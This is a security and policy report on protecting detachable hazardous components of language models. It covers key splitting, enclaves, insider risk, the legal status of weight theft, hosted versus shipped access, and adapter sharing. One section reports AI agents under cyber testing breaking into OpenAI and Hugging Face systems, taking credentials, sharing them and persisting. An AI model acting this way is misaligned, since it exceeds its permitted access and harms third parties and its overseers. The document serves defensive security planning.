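10 × 28 − 15 × 20 + 6 × 26 = 136, which also leaves a remainder of 12.

Two custodians acting together cannot narrow down the key. For each of the 31 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through that key and both of their shares, so all 31 remain equally likely. A real scheme works the same way but uses a 256-bit key and a prime much larger than 31.

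The scheme protects against both theft and loss. Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and a separate 5% chance of being lost. If one person held the whole key, both risks would be 5%. With 3-of-5 sharing, a thief needs three shares, and the chance of getting them is about 0.12%. The developer loses the key only if at least three shares are lost, which is equally unlikely. Requiring all five custodians would make theft almost impossible but raise the chance of losing the key to 23%. These figures assume the custodians' risks are independent. If all five keep their shares in the same building or on the same brand of device, a single break-in or software flaw could expose them all.

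Secret sharing works as well for the key to a 2 TB model as for the key to a component, but the model's custodians would have to act more often. A company can't assemble three people every time a public server restarts, but it could assemble them each morning, or once for each approved project, to unlock a component. Once the key is reassembled, all of it exists on some machine, and secret sharing no longer protects it.

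### While the component is running

An accelerator can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. However the developer protects the component in storage, it has to sit decrypted in the accelerator's memory, or in some other processor, while it runs. Thiergart and colleagues identify this as the reason the computing cores are attractive targets for physical attack.

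One approach runs only the sensitive part of a network inside an enclave and the rest on an ordinary accelerator. Researchers developed this for models on phones, where running a whole network in an enclave can be up to 50 times slower. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked several such designs and found them much less secure than their designers believed. The designers had trained a private model from a public one and then chosen which layers to hide. An attacker with the same public model could use it to fill in much of what was hidden.

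Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by deciding on the division before training. They kept the public model fixed, trained small private slices on top of it and put only the slices in the enclave. This gave the same protection as enclosing the entire model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier designs. The result is encouraging for a separated model with a public base, which has a similar structure. But the researchers mainly used small image classifiers and were protecting commercial secrets, and a large language model would be much harder to protect this way.

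If the enclave protects only the component, the base's signals have to enter and leave it dozens of times per token, because the component works in every layer. This is slow, and it exposes the component's inputs and outputs to anyone who controls the accelerator, who could then train an imitation on them. LoRA adapters are the most exposed because they only multiply their input by fixed numbers, which is easier to reconstruct than the more complicated calculation in a GRAM module or a REX expert. The enclave would therefore also have to disguise these signals.

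The alternative is to run the full model on an accelerator with confidential computing switched on. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that this slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for larger models and longer texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the accelerator. Loading a component for every request would add to that traffic, so it makes more sense to load it once per session. If the model is spread over many accelerators, the links between them also need protection, which could add more overhead.

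Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the quality of the protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on an enclave in the main processor, and that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (2025), by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a physical attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. They extracted the attestation keys, which also let them get around Nvidia's confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues describe another unsolved problem, in which a compromised host machine combines several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

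These physical attacks require someone to reach the machine. A developer can make that difficult by keeping a few full-model servers in a locked, guarded room, which is far easier than guarding every server in a public service. Limiting a running component to so few machines may protect it better than any current enclave does. Confidential computing would still be worth switching on, since it adds little overhead and stops many attackers who have only remote access.

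### Copies outside the vault

Making a component leaves other copies of the hazardous capability around the company, and the number depends on the method.

| Method | Where the hazardous capability sits besides the official component |
|---|---|
| GRAM | Every saved checkpoint of the training run, and any full model whose module is switched off but not deleted |
| REX | The original model, every checkpoint before excision, and copies of the full model kept for later training |
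| Adapter on a filtered base | Checkpoints of the adapter, and any model into which the developer has merged it |

Checkpoints are snapshots that a training program saves so it can resume after a failure. A long run can produce hundreds of them, and researchers often keep some to study how a model developed. With GRAM, the developer knows which weights belong to each module and can strip them from old checkpoints. With REX, the hazardous knowledge is spread through the model before relocation, so the only safe options are to delete earlier checkpoints or guard them like the full model. The adapter method leaves the fewest copies of the component, because the filtered base and its checkpoints never contained it.

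Merging can undo that advantage. To make a model faster, developers often add an adapter's numbers permanently to the base weights:

merged weights = W + BA

Anyone who has both the merged model and the base can subtract the base weights W from the merged weights and recover BA, the adapter's whole contribution. This works even though the merged file looks like an ordinary model with no labelled component. When the base is public, a merged model therefore needs the same protection as the component.

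Testing creates more copies of the weights. Before release, a developer has to measure what the full model can do, and may ask outside specialists or a government institute to test it. If these testers get the weights instead of access through a controlled interface, the weights can also be stolen from their computers. RAND's SL3 rules out giving any third-party service access to the weights. Backup systems may also copy a test server automatically, and a program that crashes may write the contents of its memory, including any loaded weights, to disk.

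The remedy is mostly careful record-keeping. RAND's later controls include a central inventory of production models and regular checks of weight files against their digital fingerprints. For a separated model, the inventory would have to list the component and every full model, checkpoint and merged file. Whole-file fingerprints would not detect a component embedded in a larger file, so the developer would need to fingerprint individual blocks of weights and search its storage for them. The developer should run the same search on the base just before publishing it, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

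### Does stealing a component count as stealing model weights?

Lawmakers wrote the current rules on weight theft with whole models in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a model weight as a single trained number in a frontier model that helps determine its output. The definition applies however small a share of the model is involved. On a plain reading, every number in a GRAM module or a set of REX experts is a model weight, at least if it belongs to a frontier model. The status of an adapter in a separate file is a little less clear, but the law counts later fine-tuning as part of a model's training, so the full model with its adapter should qualify as a frontier model.

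Large developers must also publish how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by outsiders or their own staff. A component that the developer holds back when it releases the base seems to count as unreleased weights. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with SB 53, also uses the phrase "unreleased model weights" for the files that OpenAI protects.

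The duty to report a theft is much narrower. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a developer that discovered the theft of its virology component would have no clear duty to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The same gap exists for whole models, but it matters more for a component because a thief would take it specifically for its hazardous contents.

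SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 3 billion active weights, like Qwen3.5, would need about 5,600 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than any developer uses. Every component that researchers have described so far falls outside the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally broader than California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted the theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The theft of a hazardous component would have been an obvious example. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law closely, and the narrower definition, which requires injury, appears to have replaced the earlier one.

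The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the strictest of these texts. It treats the exfiltration of a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories should report within five days even if no one is injured. Signatories should also keep a register of every device and location that holds a model's parameters, encrypt the parameters, and decrypt them only in temporary memory for legitimate use. All of this could apply to a component as written.

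The code does not address the case where a developer publishes the base but keeps the component secret. Signatories must protect a model until its parameters are publicly available for download. The better reading is that this duty still covers the full model, because it is a different model from the base and its remaining parameters are still secret. But a developer might argue that publishing 95% of the parameters ends the duty.

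A US rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No export control aimed specifically at model weights appears to have replaced it, although older rules still forbid knowingly helping foreign weapons programmes.

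Theft of the component alone would probably count as theft of model weights in California and under the EU code, if the full model is large enough for the rules to apply. Only the EU code would clearly require the developer to report the theft before anyone came to harm. Regulators could remove most of the doubt by stating in one sentence that "model weights" includes any subset of a model's parameters that substantially restores a hazardous capability when someone combines it with an available model.

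## How does separation change the risk from insiders?

Separation gives insiders a smaller file to steal, but fewer of them need access to it. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, and the term now has to include software that works with such access. Encryption and limits on outgoing data work less well against insiders than against outsiders, because insiders can already reach the weights.

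### Five kinds of insider

Careless staff might expose weights by accident, for example by saving a file in the wrong folder or copying it to a laptop to finish some work at home. After separation, fewer people can do this with hazardous weights. But separation also makes it possible to publish the full model under the base model's name by mistake. The two models are nearly the same size and give similar answers to ordinary questions, so a quick check before release could miss the error.

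Thieves act for money, out of anger at an employer, or because they think the model should be public. If the base model is already public, a thief with the last motive could release the hazardous capability by posting one small file.

A state may also pressure an employee into helping it, or get its own person hired. Separation probably helps least against this kind of insider, because the state then knows which team to target, and a planted employee can spend years working towards a transfer onto it. However, a developer can vet ten people far more thoroughly than it can vet 200.

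Contractors include data-centre technicians, outside testers and the people who label training data. Those who keep the public service running would need access only to the base model. But labellers may handle hazardous text that a thief could use to rebuild the component, so they need vetting even if they never have access to a weight file.

The newest insiders are AI agents, models that run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision, often through the same kinds of accounts that employees use. Separation lets the developer remove a skill from this kind of insider, which no employer can do with a person. An agent that fixes bugs or cleans up data could run on the base without the cybersecurity component, and would then be less able to break into the systems around it. This doesn't help when the agent's job is to test the cybersecurity component.

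### Easier to carry, and fewer people to carry it

A smaller file mainly reduces the time an insider needs to copy it. Over a typical office connection of one gigabit per second, a 2 TB model takes about four and a half hours to copy, and a 2 GB component takes 16 seconds. The component is also easy to find, because the people who work with it would know what it was even if the developer gave the file an uninformative name.

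The opposing effect is that few people need the component. Only the staff who train it, test it or run it for approved users have a use for it, whereas many engineers work on the base to make it faster, fix faults or adapt it for customers. RAND pointed out in 2024 that even these jobs mostly don't require free access to read all the weights.

Rare use also makes theft easier to spot. If 200 engineers each open the base's weights five times a day, a security team can't ask about each of the 1,000 daily events. If the approved staff open the component three times a week, the team can ask about every use. A thief on the approved list would then have to copy the file during a session that looked legitimate, or explain why they had opened it.

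### Counting the people with access

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a short access list could help. Suppose that each person with access has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning thief in a given year. The figure is invented, because the known cases are too few to estimate a real one. If n people have access and each has a chance p, then

chance of at least one thief = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 people, the chance is about 18%. With 10, it is about 1%.

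The developer can reduce the risk further with a two-person rule, under which the system releases the component only after two approved people agree. One thief among the ten is then not enough. If people decide independently, the chance that both members of a given pair turn thief in the same year is 0.001², or one in a million. Ten people make 45 pairs, so the total chance is about 45 × 0.001², or 0.005%.

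These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the other rows of this table show.

| Who can copy the component | Yearly chance that each turns thief | Yearly chance that a theft is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, each acting alone | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 people, each acting alone | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 people, two needed | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10 people, each acting alone, targeted by recruiters | 2% | 18% |
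| 10 people, two needed, targeted by recruiters | 2% | 1.6% |
| 10 people, two needed, plus 5 administrators who can bypass the rule | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The least realistic assumption is that each person's chance of stealing the component stays the same when the access list shrinks. A foreign intelligence service can concentrate its money and threats on ten people instead of choosing among 200. If this makes each of the ten 20 times as likely to steal, the short list is no safer than the long one. The two-person rule still helps a good deal in that case, though much less than it would if each person's chance had stayed the same.

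Administrators who maintain the system that enforces the rule are also a risk, because anyone who can switch it off, restore a backup or change the list of approvers can take the component alone. Five such people raise the chance of theft about a hundredfold, so they are effectively holders of the component even if they aren't on the official list. Anyone who can read an old checkpoint of the full model is effectively a holder too. During training, there may be far more than ten holders, because the engineers who keep a large run going can usually read everything in it. Splitting the component's key among custodians, or keeping it in tamper-resistant hardware, removes some of these routes.

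The two people may not act independently either. A thief can recruit a colleague, or simply ask one to approve a request that looks routine. If a thief among the ten could get a dishonest or careless approval one time in 20, the chance of theft would be about 0.05%, ten times what it would be if the two decided independently. Approvers who see dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, but if a component is rarely used, each request is unusual enough for the second person to ask what it is for.

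A two-person rule also has to cover what happens after approval. If two people unlock the component and one then works with the raw file alone, that person can copy it. The rule is much stronger if neither person can read the weights directly, or if both have to be present for the whole session.

### What insiders have taken

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding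 another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he could still download the files to his own computer.

The judge threw out all seven counts of economic espionage that August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Seven counts of trade-secret theft remained. Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

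The court called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This makes the case more worrying for a developer with a component to protect, because even a disorganised thief was able to move files out for almost a year. He also used a personal account on his employer's own cloud service, so a ban on outside storage would have to cover such accounts.

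A second case is still in court, and the defendant has not been convicted. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Staff found the device on 30 September, a few days after someone planted it, and the complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

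State involvement is disputed. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers deny that he planned to flee and say his family's trip to Saudi Arabia was for paternity leave. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors have asked the court to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. If the allegations about the room are true, they also show that counting the names on an access list can miss people who get in without being on it.

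OpenAI has separately accused another former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

None of these three cases is known to involve model weights. Insiders seem to take documents and recordings, perhaps because they are small and many employees handle them. A component would be about as easy to carry as the files in these cases, though far fewer people would handle it. There has also been at least one leak of an entire leading model, and arguably two, according to RAND, which cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

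### What developers promise about insiders

Developers' public commitments are weakest on insider risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both list a second person's approval among their controls on weights, but Anthropic's programme is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders. RAND's scale includes insiders only from SL3, so a developer could follow Google DeepMind's SL2 recommendation for biological and cyber capabilities without planning for insiders.

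Anthropic's exclusion is understandable for a model that hundreds of people work on, since stopping every skilled employee would slow all of them down, but it is harder to justify for a component. Once a developer has put the component on a few guarded machines, the remaining risk comes largely from the people allowed to use it, some of whom will be highly skilled. If only ten people have access, the developer could use measures that would be intolerable across a whole company, such as supervised sessions and a ban on personal devices in the room. The developer could therefore reasonably commit to stopping insiders from taking the component, even if it can't promise the same for the base model.

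### Software with an insider's access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tests. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

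According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys for several internal services, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private datasets. From a user's account, they also downloaded a private file belonging to a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. At 731 MB, the file was slightly larger than the biggest GRAM module described so far.

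Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a cloud computing cluster and access to the service that stores the company's passwords, keys and similar credentials. They could read 956 of these credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's accounts of the two intrusions list no private model files among what the agents accessed. The agents may still have reached some, especially since they had such broad control of some machines. The Record reported Hugging Face's early finding that nobody had tampered with its public models, but that finding does not cover whether anyone had copied private ones. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can gain an insider's access and take private files the size of a component, but there is no evidence that they took weights.

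OpenAI was slow to respond. An internal team saw an agent passing messages in an unauthorised way in late May, and an alert on 27 June flagged more of the same activity, but the responders decided not to stop the tests, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July, and OpenAI found signs that its own agents might be responsible only on 20 July. In ten days, a small component could be copied out of a company's systems many times. Agents had also used a stolen credential in May to reach a biology-related file at Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that in September an independent researcher found further probing from May.

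Agents also make the number of names on the access list a less reliable measure of insider risk. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy is inclined to get round a restriction, the others probably are too. In the July incident, agents in separate tests shared credentials and built on one another's work. Two agents should therefore never count as the two people in a two-person rule, and an agent working through an approved employee's account should count as a separate holder. It is safest to give agents no route to the component's key. An ordinary agent would not need one, and a secrets service that many agents can reach is a poor place to keep the key.

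After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and cut off researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026). A developer with a separated model could do the same to the component alone and keep the base running. But this would remove only the component's risk. Much of what the agents did in July depended on their persistence and their cooperation with one another, and both would probably stay in the base.

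## What changes when approved users get the component?

A developer can give approved users a hazardous capability by hosting the full model on its own servers and switching the component on for their accounts, or by sending them the component as a file. If the developer hosts the model, it can monitor the answers customers receive and stop providing them. Customers who have the file can use it without the developer, and so can anyone who steals it.

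### Switching the component on for one request

A developer can turn each module in a GRAM model on or off separately for each customer. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 configurations, from the base model alone to the model with all four on. A biosecurity laboratory might get only the virology module, while a security firm might get the cybersecurity and specialised code modules.

Roland and colleagues found that their 800-million-parameter model predicted virology text as well with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although they had never trained it with all four on. They also tried up to 20 modules on children's stories. The modules still kept the topics separate, but the model got slightly better at predicting the removed topics as the number of modules grew. Twenty modules can be turned on or off in more than a million combinations, too many to test, so a developer would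 probably offer a short list of combinations that it had checked.

Adapters are harder to combine. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, which stores different sets of private data in different adapters and applies only the ones a user is allowed to access. Applying several at once can make the model much worse. A developer could avoid this by training one adapter for each combination of subjects, but with four subjects, the developer would have to guard 15 files instead of four.

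### Many customers on one server

The simplest arrangement is to run a separate copy of the model for each kind of customer. Roland and colleagues point out that this is inefficient when some versions have few users. Companies that offer many adapters therefore run them all on one shared base.

*InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains how this works. The server gathers requests from different customers into a batch and does the base's part of the calculation for all of them together. It then works out each request's adapter contribution separately and adds it. Suppose that an approved customer's request produces the signal x₁ in some layer and a public user's request produces x₂. With W as the base weights and BA as the adapter's contribution, the layer computes

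approved request: Wx₁ + BAx₁

public request: Wx₂

A server could treat GRAM modules the same way, adding the virology module's output for the first request and leaving it out for the second.

Serving approved users from a machine that also serves the public saves money, but it puts the component in that machine's memory, which gives up one of the main security benefits of separation. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes typical servers that hold thousands of adapters in memory. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, keeps recently used adapters loaded in case they are needed again. A hazardous component could therefore stay in memory after the approved session ended.

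*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for running many adapters or similar variants on one base model. None of them addressed how to vet untrusted adapters or how to stop one customer's load from slowing another's requests, and only one had privacy or trust as a design goal. Their designers were mostly trying to make harmless adapters run fast, so a developer with a hazardous component should probably not run it on such a system alongside public traffic. A small group of servers reserved for approved users would sit idle some of the time, but that seems acceptable.

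### How hosted access can fail

The most obvious failure is a stolen account. Someone with an approved user's password could get answers from the full model, but not the component itself. The developer's classifiers would still screen the requests, its logs would record them, and the developer could close the account. The developer could make stolen passwords less useful by requiring a physical security key or accepting requests only from the customer's own network. Account theft is probably more likely than theft of the component, but it does less damage.

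The developer may also give the wrong people permission. An administrator might approve a whole university when only one laboratory qualified, or forget to remove a researcher who has changed jobs. The software that checks permissions can fail too. OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists one in vLLM that let people use a server without the key its operator had set. It affected many versions before vLLM's developers fixed it in 2026.

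Third, the server might mix up two requests. It could process a public user's question with the component on, or send that user an answer meant for someone else. OSV's *vLLM* (2026) describes the nearest documented case, a separate flaw in which an arithmetic error could give one user part or all of another user's result from the same batch. The developers fixed it in August. The entry does not concern adapters, but on a server that mixed approved and public requests, the same error could have sent a virology answer to a member of the public.

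Saved calculations create a subtler version of this problem. To avoid repeating work, servers store the internal signals computed for text they have already processed. Kliukovkin notes that signals computed with one adapter are generally invalid with another. If a server reused signals from an approved session in a public one, some of the component's influence would carry over. It is unclear how much hazardous knowledge could leak this way.

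Separate servers largely prevent mix-ups between approved and public users, because a public server has no component to apply by mistake. They don't prevent mix-ups between two approved customers with different permissions.

### Deciding who qualifies

Hosting depends on a sensible way to choose the approved users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying categories of knowledge to credentials. The scheme concerns "grey-zone" requests, which may be harmless or harmful depending on who is asking and why. One example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The system would answer such requests only for users with the right credential.

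Experts in each field would sort its knowledge into categories and choose a check for each one. In an example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that existing identity services would cost less than $2 per user.

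The scheme is partly a response to people who split a dangerous question into several smaller ones, which current systems often answer because each seems harmless. If a system refused grey-zone questions by default, an attacker would need a real credential as well as clever wording.

Wybitul argues that the inconvenience would be small. He estimates that even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one set of existing classifiers wrongly refuses. He acknowledges that researchers in some countries may have no way to get the required certificate, that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of facts that harmless users need. The scheme would stop many outsiders but do little about a qualified scientist with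 bad intentions, because a certificate shows only what training someone has had.

Under the proposal, a component could also serve as an alarm. The model would start answering, and if its virology expert became active, a separate program would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if the user had none. Anyone who kept the expert inactive to avoid the check would also lose its knowledge. Wybitul describes this as entirely theoretical.

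GRAM modules could not serve as an alarm for hazardous text without changes, because the model has no router to activate them. REX experts have a router, but they would be an unreliable alarm because other experts still do much of the processing of hazardous text. The alarm would also require the component to be on every server. Checking the account before loading the component lets the developer keep it on far fewer machines.

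### Restricted models in 2026

Developers already run restricted-access programmes, but for whole models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their own security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

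A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day of the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who cites Bloomberg, one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's online location. They were still using it when the story came out later that month, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

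The group seems to have gained access to the model but not its weights, so the developer could end that access once it found out. Still, a short list of customers can include many users. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access and that this made a leak almost inevitable. A developer that approves an organisation should therefore ask how many people there will use the component and give each of them a separate account.

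In June, Anthropic disabled a newer version, Mythos 5, for every customer, along with Fable 5, a limited version that was more widely available. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the company did this to comply with a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using either model. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" US firms again, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) also reports that the company was restoring access for selected organisations.

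No developer could have done this with files that customers had already downloaded. The episode also shows that restricting a whole model blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. With a detachable component, a company could switch off only the cybersecurity knowledge, although this might not satisfy an order that names whole models.

Customers may see the same episode as a reason not to depend on hosting. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter warning that taking away good defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. A hospital or power company that has built its defences around a hosted component might reasonably want a copy that nobody else can switch off.

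### Copying a skill without the file

Hosting keeps the component's weights away from customers, but customers can still learn from what it does. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an AI agent's ability an ordinary customer could copy. They tried to reproduce the performance of four strong agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in two weaker agents with open-weight models. The tests covered 20 kinds of task, from filling in court forms to analysing protein data.

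The researchers used what they could observe of the strong agents' work to revise the weaker agents' written instructions. They did not change the weaker models' weights. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed.

| Weaker agent's model | No instructions | Strong agent's instructions | After copying | Strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.1 | 30.6 | 71.9–80.2 | 69.6–80.4 |
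| Gemma 4-31B | 14.9 | 35.6 | 70.8–83.7 | 69.6–80.4 |

The strong agents' instructions alone helped the weaker agents only a little. After the full copying process, the weaker agents closed at least 85% of the performance gap in every pairing and beat the strong agent in five of the eight. On average, copying one kind of task took a single request to the strong agent, about an hour, and about $6 for help from another AI model. After that, the weaker agents no longer needed access to the strong agent, so closing the customer's account would not have undone the copying.

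Lyu and colleagues also tested four defences on five of the tasks. The most effective hid intermediate details of the strong agent's work, which reduced the copy's success rate from 79.1% to 68.2%. The copy still kept most of the strong agent's advantage. Hiding these details also makes it harder for honest customers to check the work they are paying for.

The results probably overstate the danger to a hazardous component. None of the tasks was hazardous, and the researchers chose ones that the weaker agents failed even with the strong agents' instructions. The weaker agents seem to have struggled mainly with carrying out a procedure, which better instructions can fix, but a base model without its virology component also lacks facts. An approved user could collect some of those facts from the component's answers, or train another model on the answers, but each answer would cover only a small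 part of the subject.

Copying a narrow skill from a hosted component is a much more realistic threat than copying all of its knowledge, because copying the whole subject would take a great many questions, which the developer might notice. Limiting each account's use would help, even for customers the developer trusts.

### Sending the file to the customer

Some approved users cannot use a hosted model. A government laboratory may keep its computers off the internet, or a company's rules may forbid sending confidential research to an AI developer. If the base model's weights are public, the developer can send these users just the component to attach themselves.

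Once approved users have the component, the developer has no reliable way to get it back. A contract can require the customer to delete it, and the customer can show that one copy is gone, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The developer could supply software that checks a licence before running the component, but anyone with the unencrypted weights could run them in other software that doesn't check. The developer also loses the ability to log use of the component, screen it with classifiers or ban users, just as it would after a theft.

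The number of recipients matters more for shipping than for hosting, because former customers may still have the file. Suppose that each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the component in any year. The figure is only an illustration. Then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ᴺ

where N is the number of holders added up over the years. If 40 customers hold the component for five years, N is 200 and the chance of a leak is 87%. Now suppose that 20 of the 40 customers leave each year and 20 new ones replace them. If those who leave keep their copies, the number of holders grows from 40 in the first year to 60, 80, 100 and 120. N is then 400, and the chance is 98%. With hosting, a customer who leaves simply loses access.

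Two well-known leaks followed this kind of limited sharing. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files continued to circulate. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

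A hazardous component would presumably go to fewer people than LLaMA did, and only after stricter checks. But the developer cannot safely relax those checks after the first customers behave well, because a single leak is enough to make the component available to people who were never approved.

### Marked copies and locked copies

If the developer watermarks each customer's copy with a different signature, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it and stop sending them new versions. Customers who know about the signature have a good reason to guard their copies.

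According to Mensch, the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, but people still downloaded it. A signature identifies the customer whose copy leaked, but someone else may have stolen that copy. It also helps only if a copy is found with the signature intact. Marking takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but it does not justify sending the component to someone who would otherwise be too risky.

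There is also an option between hosting the component and shipping it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that runs a private adapter and a public base model in a hardware enclave on someone else's cloud server. The adapter's owner and the customer can each verify which program is running before they send it secret data. The program decrypts the adapter only inside the enclave and returns its answers only to the customer. The tests used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

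A laboratory could use a hazardous component inside an enclave without showing its research to the developer. The developer would keep some control because it could refuse to release the decryption key for the next session. It could no longer read the requests, so it would have to put its safety classifiers inside the enclave.

The enclave's main weakness is the kind of physical attack that TEE.fail demonstrated on Intel enclaves. If the customer owned the machine, the enclave would have to resist someone who could open the case. A guarded data centre that neither the customer nor the developer controls would be safer.

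### How small model files spread

People already share small add-on files for AI models on a large scale. The best evidence comes from image generators, where hobbyists use LoRA adapters to teach a public base model a particular style, object or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studies adapters made to produce pictures of real people.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute searched two large model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, which had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer study of about 2,000 of them, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were for sexual images. Most were LoRA adapters, which could be made from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Such adapters are usually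 tens to a few hundred megabytes in size.

Many of these files were openly available even though the sites' rules banned sexual images of real people. This suggests that hosting sites might not contain a leaked component quickly. Many people already know how to download a small file and attach it to a base model.

Adapters for language models are similar in size to a hazardous component, so a sharing site could not recognise the component by its size. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models in November 2026. For base models with 8 billion parameters, the typical file was about 168 MB, larger than a module from the 800-million-parameter GRAM model. The most downloaded 1% of adapters received 30% of downloads in the previous 30 days.

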